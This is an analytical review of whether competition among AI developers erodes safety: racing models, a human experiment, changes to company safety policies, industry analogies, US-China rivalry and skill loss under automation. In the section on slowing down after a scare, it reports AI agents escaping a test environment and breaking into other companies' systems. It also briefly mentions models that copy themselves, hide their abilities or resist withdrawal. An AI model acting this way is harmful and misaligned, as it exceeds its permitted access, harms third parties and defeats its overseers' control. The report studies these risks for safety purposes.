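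Pacing means staying level with the safety threshold by advancing at speed *g*. In the simplest case, the hazard is constant above the threshold. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, if both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is 0.5. If one firm paces while its rival races, the pacing firm's profit grows more slowly by (1 − *g*)α, which is 1. So the firms prefer pacing together once the hazard exceeds 0.5, but a firm has reason to pace against a rival that always races only if the hazard exceeds 1.

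The table gives the value of racing and pacing to each firm when both start level on the threshold, as a multiple of its initial rate of profit and with a discount rate of 3. (Discounting means counting later profits for less.)

| Hazard above the threshold | Both race | Both pace | Possible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing |

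With a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing, but whether they do depends on what each expects of the other. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh with an equivalent hazard, a firm slightly ahead of its rival paces while the rival keeps racing, then resumes racing once the rival catches up. It earns 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. That loss of only 1.5 per cent is enough to make the firm race. This is a coordination problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because the firm would willingly pace if its rival did too.

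With a hazard of 0.4, neither firm regrets the race, because both discount the future so heavily that they value faster growth now more than survival later. Yet if they race forever at a constant hazard, a catastrophe is eventually certain. The technology that is less dangerous at any moment therefore leads to the worse outcome, because its hazard is too low to make the firms stop.

Firms can also start pacing too late. While they wait above the threshold for safety to catch up, the danger continues and their profits don't grow. With a hazard of 0.9, waiting stops being worthwhile once the frontier is about 0.06 above the threshold, a distance that two racing firms cover in an eighth of a unit of time. (A racing firm gains one unit of capability per unit of time.) Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* were 0.9, joint pacing would be worthwhile at any hazard above 0.1.

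*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) supports the general pattern with a different kind of model, built to interpret how people behaved in a laboratory game. More successful strategies become more common in the model, without players calculating ahead. Unsafe development moves a player forward 1.5 steps a round instead of 1, but adds to that player's own risk of a setback. When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, always developing unsafely is the dominant strategy. At 60 per cent, the dominant strategy starts unsafe and then responds to the rival's last move. At 90 per cent, it starts safe and then responds in the same way. These results assume that success strongly determines which strategies spread. A version with much more random behaviour fits the human players better, but no strategy clearly dominates in it.

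But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about deterrence. In its model, the loss from a catastrophe enters every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out when a player decides when to deploy, and even an enormous catastrophe deters nobody. The papers seem to disagree because they differ on whether a developer can make itself safer by waiting. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a leader that pauses holds back the frontier, at least until its rival catches up. If a catastrophe would be just as likely and just as harmful whoever went first, fear of it would give nobody a reason to let a rival go ahead.

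### What rivals can see

When the danger is moderate, the threat of a race can keep two firms pacing. Each paces as long as it sees the other pacing, and races otherwise. The threat works less well if companies use their newest models internally for months before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh model this delay as a fixed lag before a rival can see a new capability. A firm that cheats can race unnoticed until the lag ends, and by then it has a lasting lead.

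With the numbers used above and a hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.400 to each firm. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival sees it at once, but 0.410 if the rival sees it after a lag of one unit of time. Pacing and cheating are worth the same at a lag of about 0.6, and the agreement fails at any longer lag. With a hazard below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain pacing however quickly they see each other's progress. With a hazard above 1, they can sustain it at any lag, though whenever there is a lag, it is always possible that both firms race instead.

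This is compatible with the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that teams were safer when they knew less, because the teams in their model choose only once and cannot respond to each other. All they can learn from information is how desperate their position is or how closely they are pursued. Firms that meet repeatedly can use information to check whether their rivals are keeping their word. Inspections that confirm both sides have slowed down may therefore end a race, even though publishing a ranking of their capabilities may intensify it.

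Even that kind of openness can backfire. In the model in *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart, and the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it. If each firm sees immediately when its rival stops, and each knows the other is rational, the race ends by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too. If firms learn of each other's stopping slowly enough, they may never stop, in which case catastrophe is certain.

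Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival might be a reckless type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in catastrophe. When trust is moderate, the firms may either stop immediately or race until catastrophe. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At moderate trust, better monitoring also tempts a firm to keep going until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore undo an agreement, though a larger improvement would restore it.

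### How much of the hurry comes from the prize?

Fear of a rival is only one reason to hurry. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much it matters compared with the others. Gan considers three labs going through a takeoff period, which begins when a model can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when a model surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Slower labs have more time to develop safety knowledge, which reduces the danger at every later stage.

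In Gan's model, racing labs spend half their computing power on this research, finish in 18 months and run a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their combined payoff, they would spend 0.06 per cent and take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 per cent. They would still finish with so small a share because their computing power doubles every six months. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are judgements that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

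To explain the gap, Gan calculates how much danger another month of delay would have to remove before a lab accepted it. The measure is cumulative hazard, which is the monthly danger added up over the whole period. The calculation has three parts:

- *Discounting.* The labs discount the future by 3 per cent a year, or 0.25 per cent a month. Labs acting as one would accept any delay that removed at least that much hazard.
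- *Harm to others.* A racing lab endangers all three labs but counts only its own loss, a third of the total. It therefore demands three times as much in return for waiting, which adds 0.50.
- *The contest for the prize.* A month's delay also lowers a lab's chance of commercial leadership, at a cost of 2.5 per cent of what it expects to earn. Since it counts only a third of the benefit of waiting, this adds three times 2.5, or 7.5.

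The total is about 8.3 per cent a month, 33 times what the labs would require if they acted together. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 per cent, closing 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab instead counted the harm to the others in full, the chance would fall to 33 per cent, closing 61 per cent of the gap. The two shares overlap because the motives multiply each other, so much of the danger needs both, as with smoking and drinking. Averaged over the two orders in which one could remove the motives, the contest for the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the gap.

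The 7.5 was also inferred from other assumptions, not observed. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then set the strength of the contest so that labs would choose to spend that much. With these settings, a lab a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all three are level. That is plausible, but labs might also hurry because they think the danger is much lower than 75 per cent.

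If racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the hurdle falls from 8.3 to 1.7 per cent a month and the contest's average share falls to 44 per cent. If the chance is below about 12 per cent, discounting and disregard for others would explain the assumed speed without any contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher's estimate is 5 to 10 per cent, but argues that the chance during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates. The same observed speed could therefore come from a fierce contest or from developers thinking the danger is low.

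Racing also offsets part of any improvement in safety. Suppose safety research became a quarter more productive. If the racing labs kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But they would speed up, raising their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, and the chance would fall only to 66 per cent. A stronger safeguard can therefore lead developers to take more of the risk it was meant to contain.

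One lab's restraint lowers the risk much less than a common rule does. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, its rivals slow only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, finding that rivals should slow down when one firm convincingly commits to safety. In Gan's model, the rivals' response to a small cut depends on how large the prize is compared with what the labs would earn without it. If the prize were smaller than Gan assumes, the rivals would speed up.

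### When competition does no harm

Competition is harmless in these models when cutting corners gains little. In *Racing to the precipice*, two teams that know nothing about capabilities take complete precautions if µ is at least 2*e*. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, racing carries no danger until the frontier reaches the safety threshold, so an early race could be harmless even if a later one is deadly. Slowing down is also pointless if the extra time doesn't make anyone safer. When Gan assumes that safety knowledge never grows, a delay only prolongs the labs' exposure to danger, and even the common rule would not slow them.

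Competition can also improve safety directly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety is hard to separate from product quality. A coding assistant that deletes a customer's files is both unsafe and a poor product, and its maker will lose business to a more reliable rival. Fierce competition should therefore lead developers to spend considerably on preventing many kinds of accident. The argument is weaker for rare catastrophes, because customers can't compare products on a failure that has never happened. They would still buy a model that behaves well in ordinary use but badly in exceptional circumstances.

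Writers disagree more about how the number of competitors affects the danger. In Gan's main case, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that splitting up an industry makes it more dangerous. But in Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), players push a risky activity towards an unknown threshold that threatens them all. There, the danger comes from having a second competitor, and further competitors make the players less reckless. Polborn also co-authored Bueno de Mesquita's 2026 model, so the difference lies in the assumptions. In the 2026 model, developers divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety, while in the 2025 model, players choose how far to push a single dangerous activity. Merging companies would reduce the danger in some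 of these models, but no general theorem shows that fewer rivals are safer.

Rivals can also share what they know. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which the lagging side gives up a dangerous technology in exchange for other discoveries from the leader. Whether the bargain can hold depends partly on the size of the gap between them. Gan supposes instead that every lab publishes its capability findings at once. No lab can then get ahead, and all of them slow to the pace of the common rule without enforcement. However, Gan considers only the danger of misaligned AI and leaves out foreign rivals. Barnett and Scher's warning about proliferation also applies, because published findings would reach people who want to misuse them.

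### What the models leave out

The developers in these models consider only their own losses. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a disaster matters to the firms only because it ends their profits. Gan's common rule is likewise designed to serve the labs, without regard for the public. So even the pace that developers would agree on could be far too fast for everyone else. But executives who care about more than profit would slow down sooner than these models predict.

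Safety is also much simpler in the models than in a real company, because it is a single number, either a share of the budget or a threshold that rises by itself. None of the models includes several safeguards that might fail together, so none can show whether a race makes joint failures more common. The models explain why a developer would spend less on safety, but not which tests it would drop or what those tests would have caught.

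The most doubtful assumption may be that developers agree about the danger. Armstrong and his co-authors, Fudenberg and Koh, and Gan all assume that every developer correctly understands how risk depends on its choices, but real developers disagree widely. With the numbers used above, a firm that believed the hazard was 1.2 would pace, while one that believed it was 0.4 would race, and no assurance from its rival would change its mind. The rival would then have to decide whether to follow. Polborn finds that the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity the group can settle on, and a developer may be reckless simply because it has underestimated the danger.

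## Do people, companies and states cut safety when they race?

Formal models can explain why competitors might take risks with safety, but they can't show whether real people would. Fernández Domingos and Han tested this in an experiment published in July 2026. They recruited people online and paired them, and each player ran a company racing against their partner's. The analysis covers 338 players from 172 pairs.

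In every round, both players chose at the same moment between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Unsafe also earned a player more points immediately. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a one in five chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average and neither player knew which would be the last. When it ended, the player who had gone further won 100 points, or each won 50 if they were level.

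A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. A player who lost the race faced no setback. These rules give the following expected points to players who make the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
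|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, Unsafe is the better choice against either kind of rival. At 60 and 90 per cent, matching the rival is better, so two players who trust each other can both do well by staying Safe. But against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player can win by half a step with one Unsafe move in nine rounds. Even in the riskiest version, that move brings only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, and it raises the player's expected points from 59 to about 99. This makes it less surprising that participants often chose Unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90 per cent.

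Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data. They expected people to make fewer Unsafe choices when the risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, to predict how they played. Neither prediction held, and the rate of Unsafe choices was almost identical at the two risk levels. The researchers added the 10 per cent version afterwards to test whether it would produce a larger contrast.

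Among the other patterns, the clearest was that players responded to their opponent's last move. When a player was level with the opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The effect of position in the race was less reliable. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one version of the analysis, but in another the effect was small enough that it could have been due to chance. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that being further ahead slightly raised those odds.

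Fernández Domingos and Han interpret the effect of position as fear of falling behind, but the game's rules allow another explanation. Only a winner can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose can collect the extra points for Unsafe at no risk. A real developer that was losing a race could still be harmed if its system failed, and so could other people. The game does not include harm to others.

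The experiment also can't show that competition itself makes people take risks, because every participant had a rival and the same prize to win. A direct test would need some players who worked alone or whose reward didn't depend on finishing first. Older contest experiments come closer to such a test. According to Fernández Domingos and Han, people in those studies often took more risks when the winner took most of the reward or when they were unlikely to win, though the effect varied with the rules and with how earlier contests had gone.

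In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game and extended it to as many as five players. The models had no strategy in common. Models that chose Unsafe equally often could react quite differently to a rival's move, and the rate of Unsafe choices didn't steadily rise or fall as rivals were added. Models that could recite the rules sometimes lost track of the score or miscalculated their expected winnings, and rewording the game without changing it altered some of their choices. We can learn very little from these results about how people race, but they suggest that researchers shouldn't use language models as substitutes for human players.

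### What developers have changed

AI companies race for much higher stakes than players in an online game, but it is harder to tell whether racing causes them to cut safety, because a company that drops a precaution during a race might have dropped it anyway. The best evidence of the cause is usually the company's own explanation, but this may not be reliable, since it is more comfortable to blame competitors than to admit that a promise was inconvenient.

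The most obvious sign of a company cutting safety would be shorter testing. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had cut the time that testers had to examine new models from months to days. Anonymous people familiar with the testing blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI attributed the change to more efficient tests, some of them automated. A news report from the same month, *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab* (2025), notes that the company was relying more on automated evaluations to speed up product development. The cut in testing time doesn't show how much protection was lost, because an automated test may do in an hour what used to take a week, though it can only check for problems that somebody thought to include.

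Companies have also released models without first publishing the documents that describe their safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its document about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying the model was not among its most advanced. Neither company gave competition as the reason, so the timing is the only basis for blaming the race. A company may have run the tests even if it publishes the document late, but outsiders can't find fault with them before the public starts using the model.

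The best-documented case is Anthropic, the maker of Claude. In 2023 it promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained that promise. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy required particular safeguards at each level of capability, and that Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it didn't have them. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026.

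Anthropic itself named competition as a reason for easing its safety restrictions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a company statement that cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic's stated reason is therefore that it expected a pause to weaken its position against competitors, not that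 a pause had already done so.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi considers competition an oversimplified explanation, though not a wrong one, and reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in some circumstances. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is the case that the models of racing describe. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that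 case, but it no longer promises to.

Other changes to the same policy are weaker evidence of racing. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between its full assessments from three months to six. It said the shorter interval made teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing, so the change may have improved the tests even though it looks like a relaxation. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees working for a foreign state, from the people its next security standard had to stop. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The timing is suspicious, but Anthropic's stated reason was that the dangers that concerned it at that level of capability did not depend much on an employee stealing the model.

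### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

The safety policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind account for rivals in a different way. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. More than a year later, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

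Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company consider other public models when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. If those models are about as capable and have few protections, releasing another probably adds little risk. The company may also judge that its security against theft is adequate if it matches the security others apply to similar models.

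Both policies allow weaker safeguards in response to competition, though this doesn't show that either company has used this permission. The argument for allowing it is reasonable up to a point. A criminal who can already get help from one unguarded model gains little from a second, so a company that refuses to release its own unguarded model prevents little harm and may lose customers.

The argument fails for a model that might act on unintended aims, because every such model is a separate chance of disaster. Suppose four careless developers each run a 1 per cent chance of losing control of their system. The chance that at least one of them will is 3.9 per cent. An equally careless fifth developer raises it to 4.9 per cent, adding almost as much danger as it would alone. Google DeepMind's policy partly reflects this. Its rule for releasing models that people might misuse includes a comparison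 with other models' protections, but its rule for releasing models that could automate AI research does not. OpenAI's clause covers high-risk systems in general, and how it works in practice depends largely on how strictly the company judges the effect on overall risk.

Even with misuse, if every company keeps its safeguards only slightly above the weakest in the industry, the others can lower theirs whenever the weakest company does. Each could truthfully say that it was more careful than somebody else and had added little to the existing danger, while the whole industry became less safe. The first company to go lower does most of the damage, and a policy based only on the marginal effect of later releases does nothing to stop that company.

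Some revisions have made safety frameworks stricter. frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the April 2026 version begins to track some risks earlier and adds security measures against insiders and well-funded criminals. OpenAI's 2025 revision was mixed. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), it added categories for models that could copy themselves or hide their abilities, but ended specific tests of persuasion, an area where recent models had already reached "medium" risk. Axios does not link the decision to end those tests to a rival.

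### Slowing down after a scare

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into other companies' systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. The company estimated that its expanded monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored, and reported "great cost and delays" to its research. Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training again in September after another escape. At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that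 developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models.

Both the pauses and this call for documentation came after something had already gone wrong. The pauses count against the simplest account of racing, in which no company can stop alone. OpenAI, a leading developer, gave up weeks of training while its rivals were free to carry on. This fits better with the models in which firms slow down once the danger is high enough. But two weeks is a short time. In the same summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition stating that competitive pressure prevented any one company from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI's pauses show that a company can stop briefly, but not whether it would accept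 a pause that made it lose the lead.

Competitive haste may explain why containment was too weak in the July incident, but that is an inference. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools, and that it had deliberately left some safeguards off during the test. Testers have an ordinary reason to switch safeguards off, since they want to know what a model can do without them. Gioino quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, who thought that missing safeguards and too little adversarial testing were "potentially a factor" in recent incidents, but Chan did not blame competition.

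### Rivalry in medicines and aviation

Other industries have competed for decades over products that can kill people. Drug companies race to be first with a new treatment, since the first often takes much of the market. But they can't win by skipping clinical trials, because in most countries a regulator must examine the results before a company can sell a new medicine. Companies still compete on how fast they run trials and which drugs they develop, but they all have to meet the same minimum requirement.

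Haste can also weaken a regulator's safety checks. Since 1992 the American drug regulator has worked to deadlines for deciding on new medicines. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in 2008 that drugs it approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to run into serious safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market. Difficult applications may take longer to review, which would explain part of the pattern, and the pressure came from deadlines rather than competitors. Still, the study links rushed reviews to later harm, which nobody has yet done for AI with comparable data.

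Nancy Rose's study of 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986 found that lower profits were associated with higher accident rates, particularly among smaller carriers. An earlier study by Devra Golbe found no clear relationship between profits and accidents. Flying in the United States also kept getting safer after 1978, when the government stopped controlling fares and routes and competition became much fiercer. These findings are compatible, because financial pressure may lead some airlines to take more risks even while better aircraft, training and regulation make the whole industry safer. Similarly, a falling rate of AI failures would not prove that racing was harmless, because the rate might have fallen faster without racing.

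Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A committee of the US House of Representatives, which had access to internal records, concluded in 2020 that great pressure to compete with a new Airbus model had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. A single faulty sensor could cause the aircraft's software to push the nose down. Boeing resisted requiring simulator training, which would have made the aircraft less attractive to airlines. The regulator had left much of the safety review to Boeing's own employees. The committee also blamed concealment and poor oversight, so competition was one cause among several. But competition affected the design, the training and the review together, and a common cause like this is dangerous because it can weaken several safeguards at once.

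In aviation and medicine, outside authorities can stop a product. AI developers have written most of their own safety thresholds, although newer laws in California and the European Union now add requirements. The experience of aviation and medicine is therefore reassuring about competition under enforceable rules, but much less so where companies can rewrite the promises they compete under.

### Is China in the same race?

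When states compete, some people think that losing would be worse than taking a large risk. The best-known case for racing comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead of China. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), he feared that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could make a totalitarian government permanent. He also thought that a lead would help with safety, because a country a year ahead could spend some of that year making its systems safe and could negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

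The point about safety is a serious one, because a leader with a rival just behind it has little time to spare. Anthropic makes a similar argument when it promises to delay if it is clearly ahead. But the plan works only if the leader knows how large its lead is and chooses to use it for safety, and both are doubtful. Rendall and colleagues observe that nobody can count AI capability the way they can count missiles, so the two sides may disagree about who is ahead. They cite the view that espionage could quickly erase a lead. They also argue that the current American administration wants to dominate in AI but has shown little concern for whether a superintelligent system would do as its makers intended.

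Their other objections are that China might attack before the United States reached a decisive advantage, or might win the race, and that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home. Winning would also be worth nothing if the winner couldn't control the system it built. But someone who thinks that a misaligned system is very unlikely, and that Chinese dominance would be very bad, could still rationally prefer to race, so the disagreement is as much about those two judgements as about the logic.

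A race could also make war between great powers more likely, and such a war is a standard example of an enabler. Rendall and colleagues expect competition to push armed forces towards automated decisions that leave less time for thought in a crisis. States have also started preventive wars because they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. The researchers think a preventive war over AI is less likely while leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction, but more likely if one side could see that the other's systems were improving very quickly. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and the United States and China might fight over the island anyway.

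All of this assumes that China is racing for the same thing, which Rendall and colleagues doubt. They see neither the secrecy nor the strict control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders have not publicly talked or acted as though they meant to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has studied the rhetoric of the race and considers the story of a Chinese bid for superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors are technology companies that would benefit from lighter regulation. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in such a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China.

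Some evidence suggests that China is racing towards superintelligence. Chinese developers release strong models that anyone can download and run, and Axios reports that these are closing the gap with American ones. In September 2025 the head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, publicly described superintelligence as a goal. A secret government programme would leave little public trace. On balance, China and the United States appear to be competing hard over AI in general, but a Chinese state race to superintelligence remains unproven.

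The belief that countries are racing can have effects whether or not it is true. If American policy assumes there is a race, China may decide that it has to compete. Rendall and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. It is harder to establish whether this is officials' real reason for wanting fewer rules, and how much safety the missing rules would have provided.

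### From hurried work to catastrophe

Racing could lead to a large-scale disaster by weakening particular safeguards, but the evidence that haste weakens them is uneven. The evidence about testing before release comes mainly from press reports based on anonymous sources. OpenAI has documented gaps in containment and monitoring, but has not documented a link between those gaps and competition. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between states would also encourage secrecy, take time and money away from safety research, and make it harder for the rival states to work on safety together. These effects are plausible, but they have been predicted rather than measured.

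The evidence that racing weakens safety is strongest for companies' willingness to stop. Anthropic gave up a promise to pause and named its competitors as a reason, and OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system. Being willing to stop matters most when other safeguards have failed. A company that misses a flaw in testing can still prevent much of the harm by halting the system once the flaw appears. If it keeps the system running because a rival is close behind, the harm may continue and spread.

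To show that racing caused harm, an investigation would have to establish that competition shortened a test, that the full test would have caught a flaw, and that the flaw then did harm. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI over its GPT-4o model allege such a chain, but no public investigation of an AI system has established one, as the House committee did for the 737 MAX. The harm from the 737 MAX stopped at two crashes because regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, in the United States for twenty months. A hurried AI release would end in catastrophe only if the system did its damage before anyone could withdraw it, did damage on a scale that made withdrawal useless, or could resist withdrawal. Whether AI systems could do that depends on their capabilities and on how people use them. Competition can bring such systems into use sooner and with weaker checks, but evidence that companies hurry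 doesn't show that their systems could cause a catastrophe.

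## Does relying on AI erode the skills needed to check it?

Racing leaves people less time to check an AI system, and losing expertise could leave them unable to check it even with enough time. The worry about losing expertise is decades older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described what happened when computers took over routine control of industrial plants. Designers automated the tasks they knew how to specify and left the rest to a human operator, who had to watch the machine and take over when something went wrong.

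Taking over from automation is harder than routine manual control, because the plant is probably behaving abnormally and there may be little time to think. Bainbridge argued that the operator therefore needs more skill than before, yet no longer gets daily practice. Someone who once ran a plant by hand may handle the controls like a beginner after years of only monitoring it. Understanding fades too, since people learn how a plant behaves by adjusting it and seeing what happens. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which nobody could expect later generations to have. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because operators rarely have to step in.

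### Three ways to lose a skill

An expert can lose a skill through disuse. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, reserves the word "deskilling" for this case. The loss is fairly easy to notice, because the expert's results can be compared with their earlier ones. In principle it is also easy to fix, because the expert can start practising again.

A beginner who has AI help from the start may never acquire the skill. This may be hard to notice, because there are no earlier results to compare with and the beginner's work may look excellent.

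A profession can also stop training successors. Each of its experts may be as good as ever, but the skill disappears as they retire.

Skills can erode even when no one is lazy or short-sighted. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that decides how much to spend on keeping its staff able to find errors without an automated checker. Extra human skill improves everyday detection less when the checker is better, so the organisation spends less on skill. In the paper's illustration, an organisation with a weak checker detects 86.8 per cent of errors while the checker works and 75 per cent when it first fails. With the best checker, the figures are 99.3 and 21.5 per cent.

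At those rates, the better checker would catch more errors overall unless it was unavailable nearly a fifth of the time. A manager who looks only at the average therefore has a good reason to let staff lose their checking skills. The staff are then least able to find errors when they have to work alone.

### What a test without AI can show

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) separates the tool-removal cost, which is the help a person loses when an AI tool is taken away, from the effect of past AI use on later unaided work. Suppose an analyst finds 70 out of 100 errors by herself and 90 with an AI tool. If she loses access to the tool after a year and finds 70 again, her results have dropped by 20, but she has lost no skill. If she finds only 60, that would suggest her own skill has declined.

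Lower scores among people who practise with AI don't necessarily mean that they have lost skill. If analysts who practise with AI improve from 70 to 75 while analysts who practise alone improve from 70 to 85, the AI users have learned less, but they haven't got worse. Ordinary school and workplace records are even harder to interpret. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes students who scored far higher on assignments with AI available than on supervised exams without it. The assignments and exams also differed in format, stakes and timing, so AI may explain only part of the gap.

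Oversight depends on whether the analyst can find the AI's errors, which is a separate skill from doing the work herself. She might become slow at writing reports and still spot a false figure in one. Most studies measure how well people perform with AI and after it is taken away, but don't test how well they find its errors.

### Pilots

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than people in most professions. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports a simulator test of 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, mostly in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation. They flew some stretches with the autopilot and others by hand, while the researchers recorded how often they strayed from the assigned course, speed or altitude.

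The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, though only two of the 16 ever practised with all the automatic steering aids off. Their navigation was much worse. Without the computer, they had to track their position using radio beacons, and only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven missed, by two nautical miles or more, the point where they had to abandon the landing, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. They could still operate the beacon equipment, but they lost track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next.

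Casner and colleagues also secretly switched off the system that warns pilots of instrument failures, then introduced three instrument faults. The pilots almost always noticed that something was odd. But 12 of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, and only nine correctly diagnosed a faulty heading indicator.

This study is one of the few direct tests of whether people who rely on automation can cope when it fails silently. But it has two large gaps. The researchers tested each pilot only once, with no record of how well that pilot had navigated years earlier, and had no comparison group that had flown without automation, so some of the errors may be ones any pilot would make. Pilots who said they practised recognising instrument faults did no better than the others, which counts against the idea that disuse explains the results,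 unless airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more tended to make more navigation errors, so attention may matter as much as practice.

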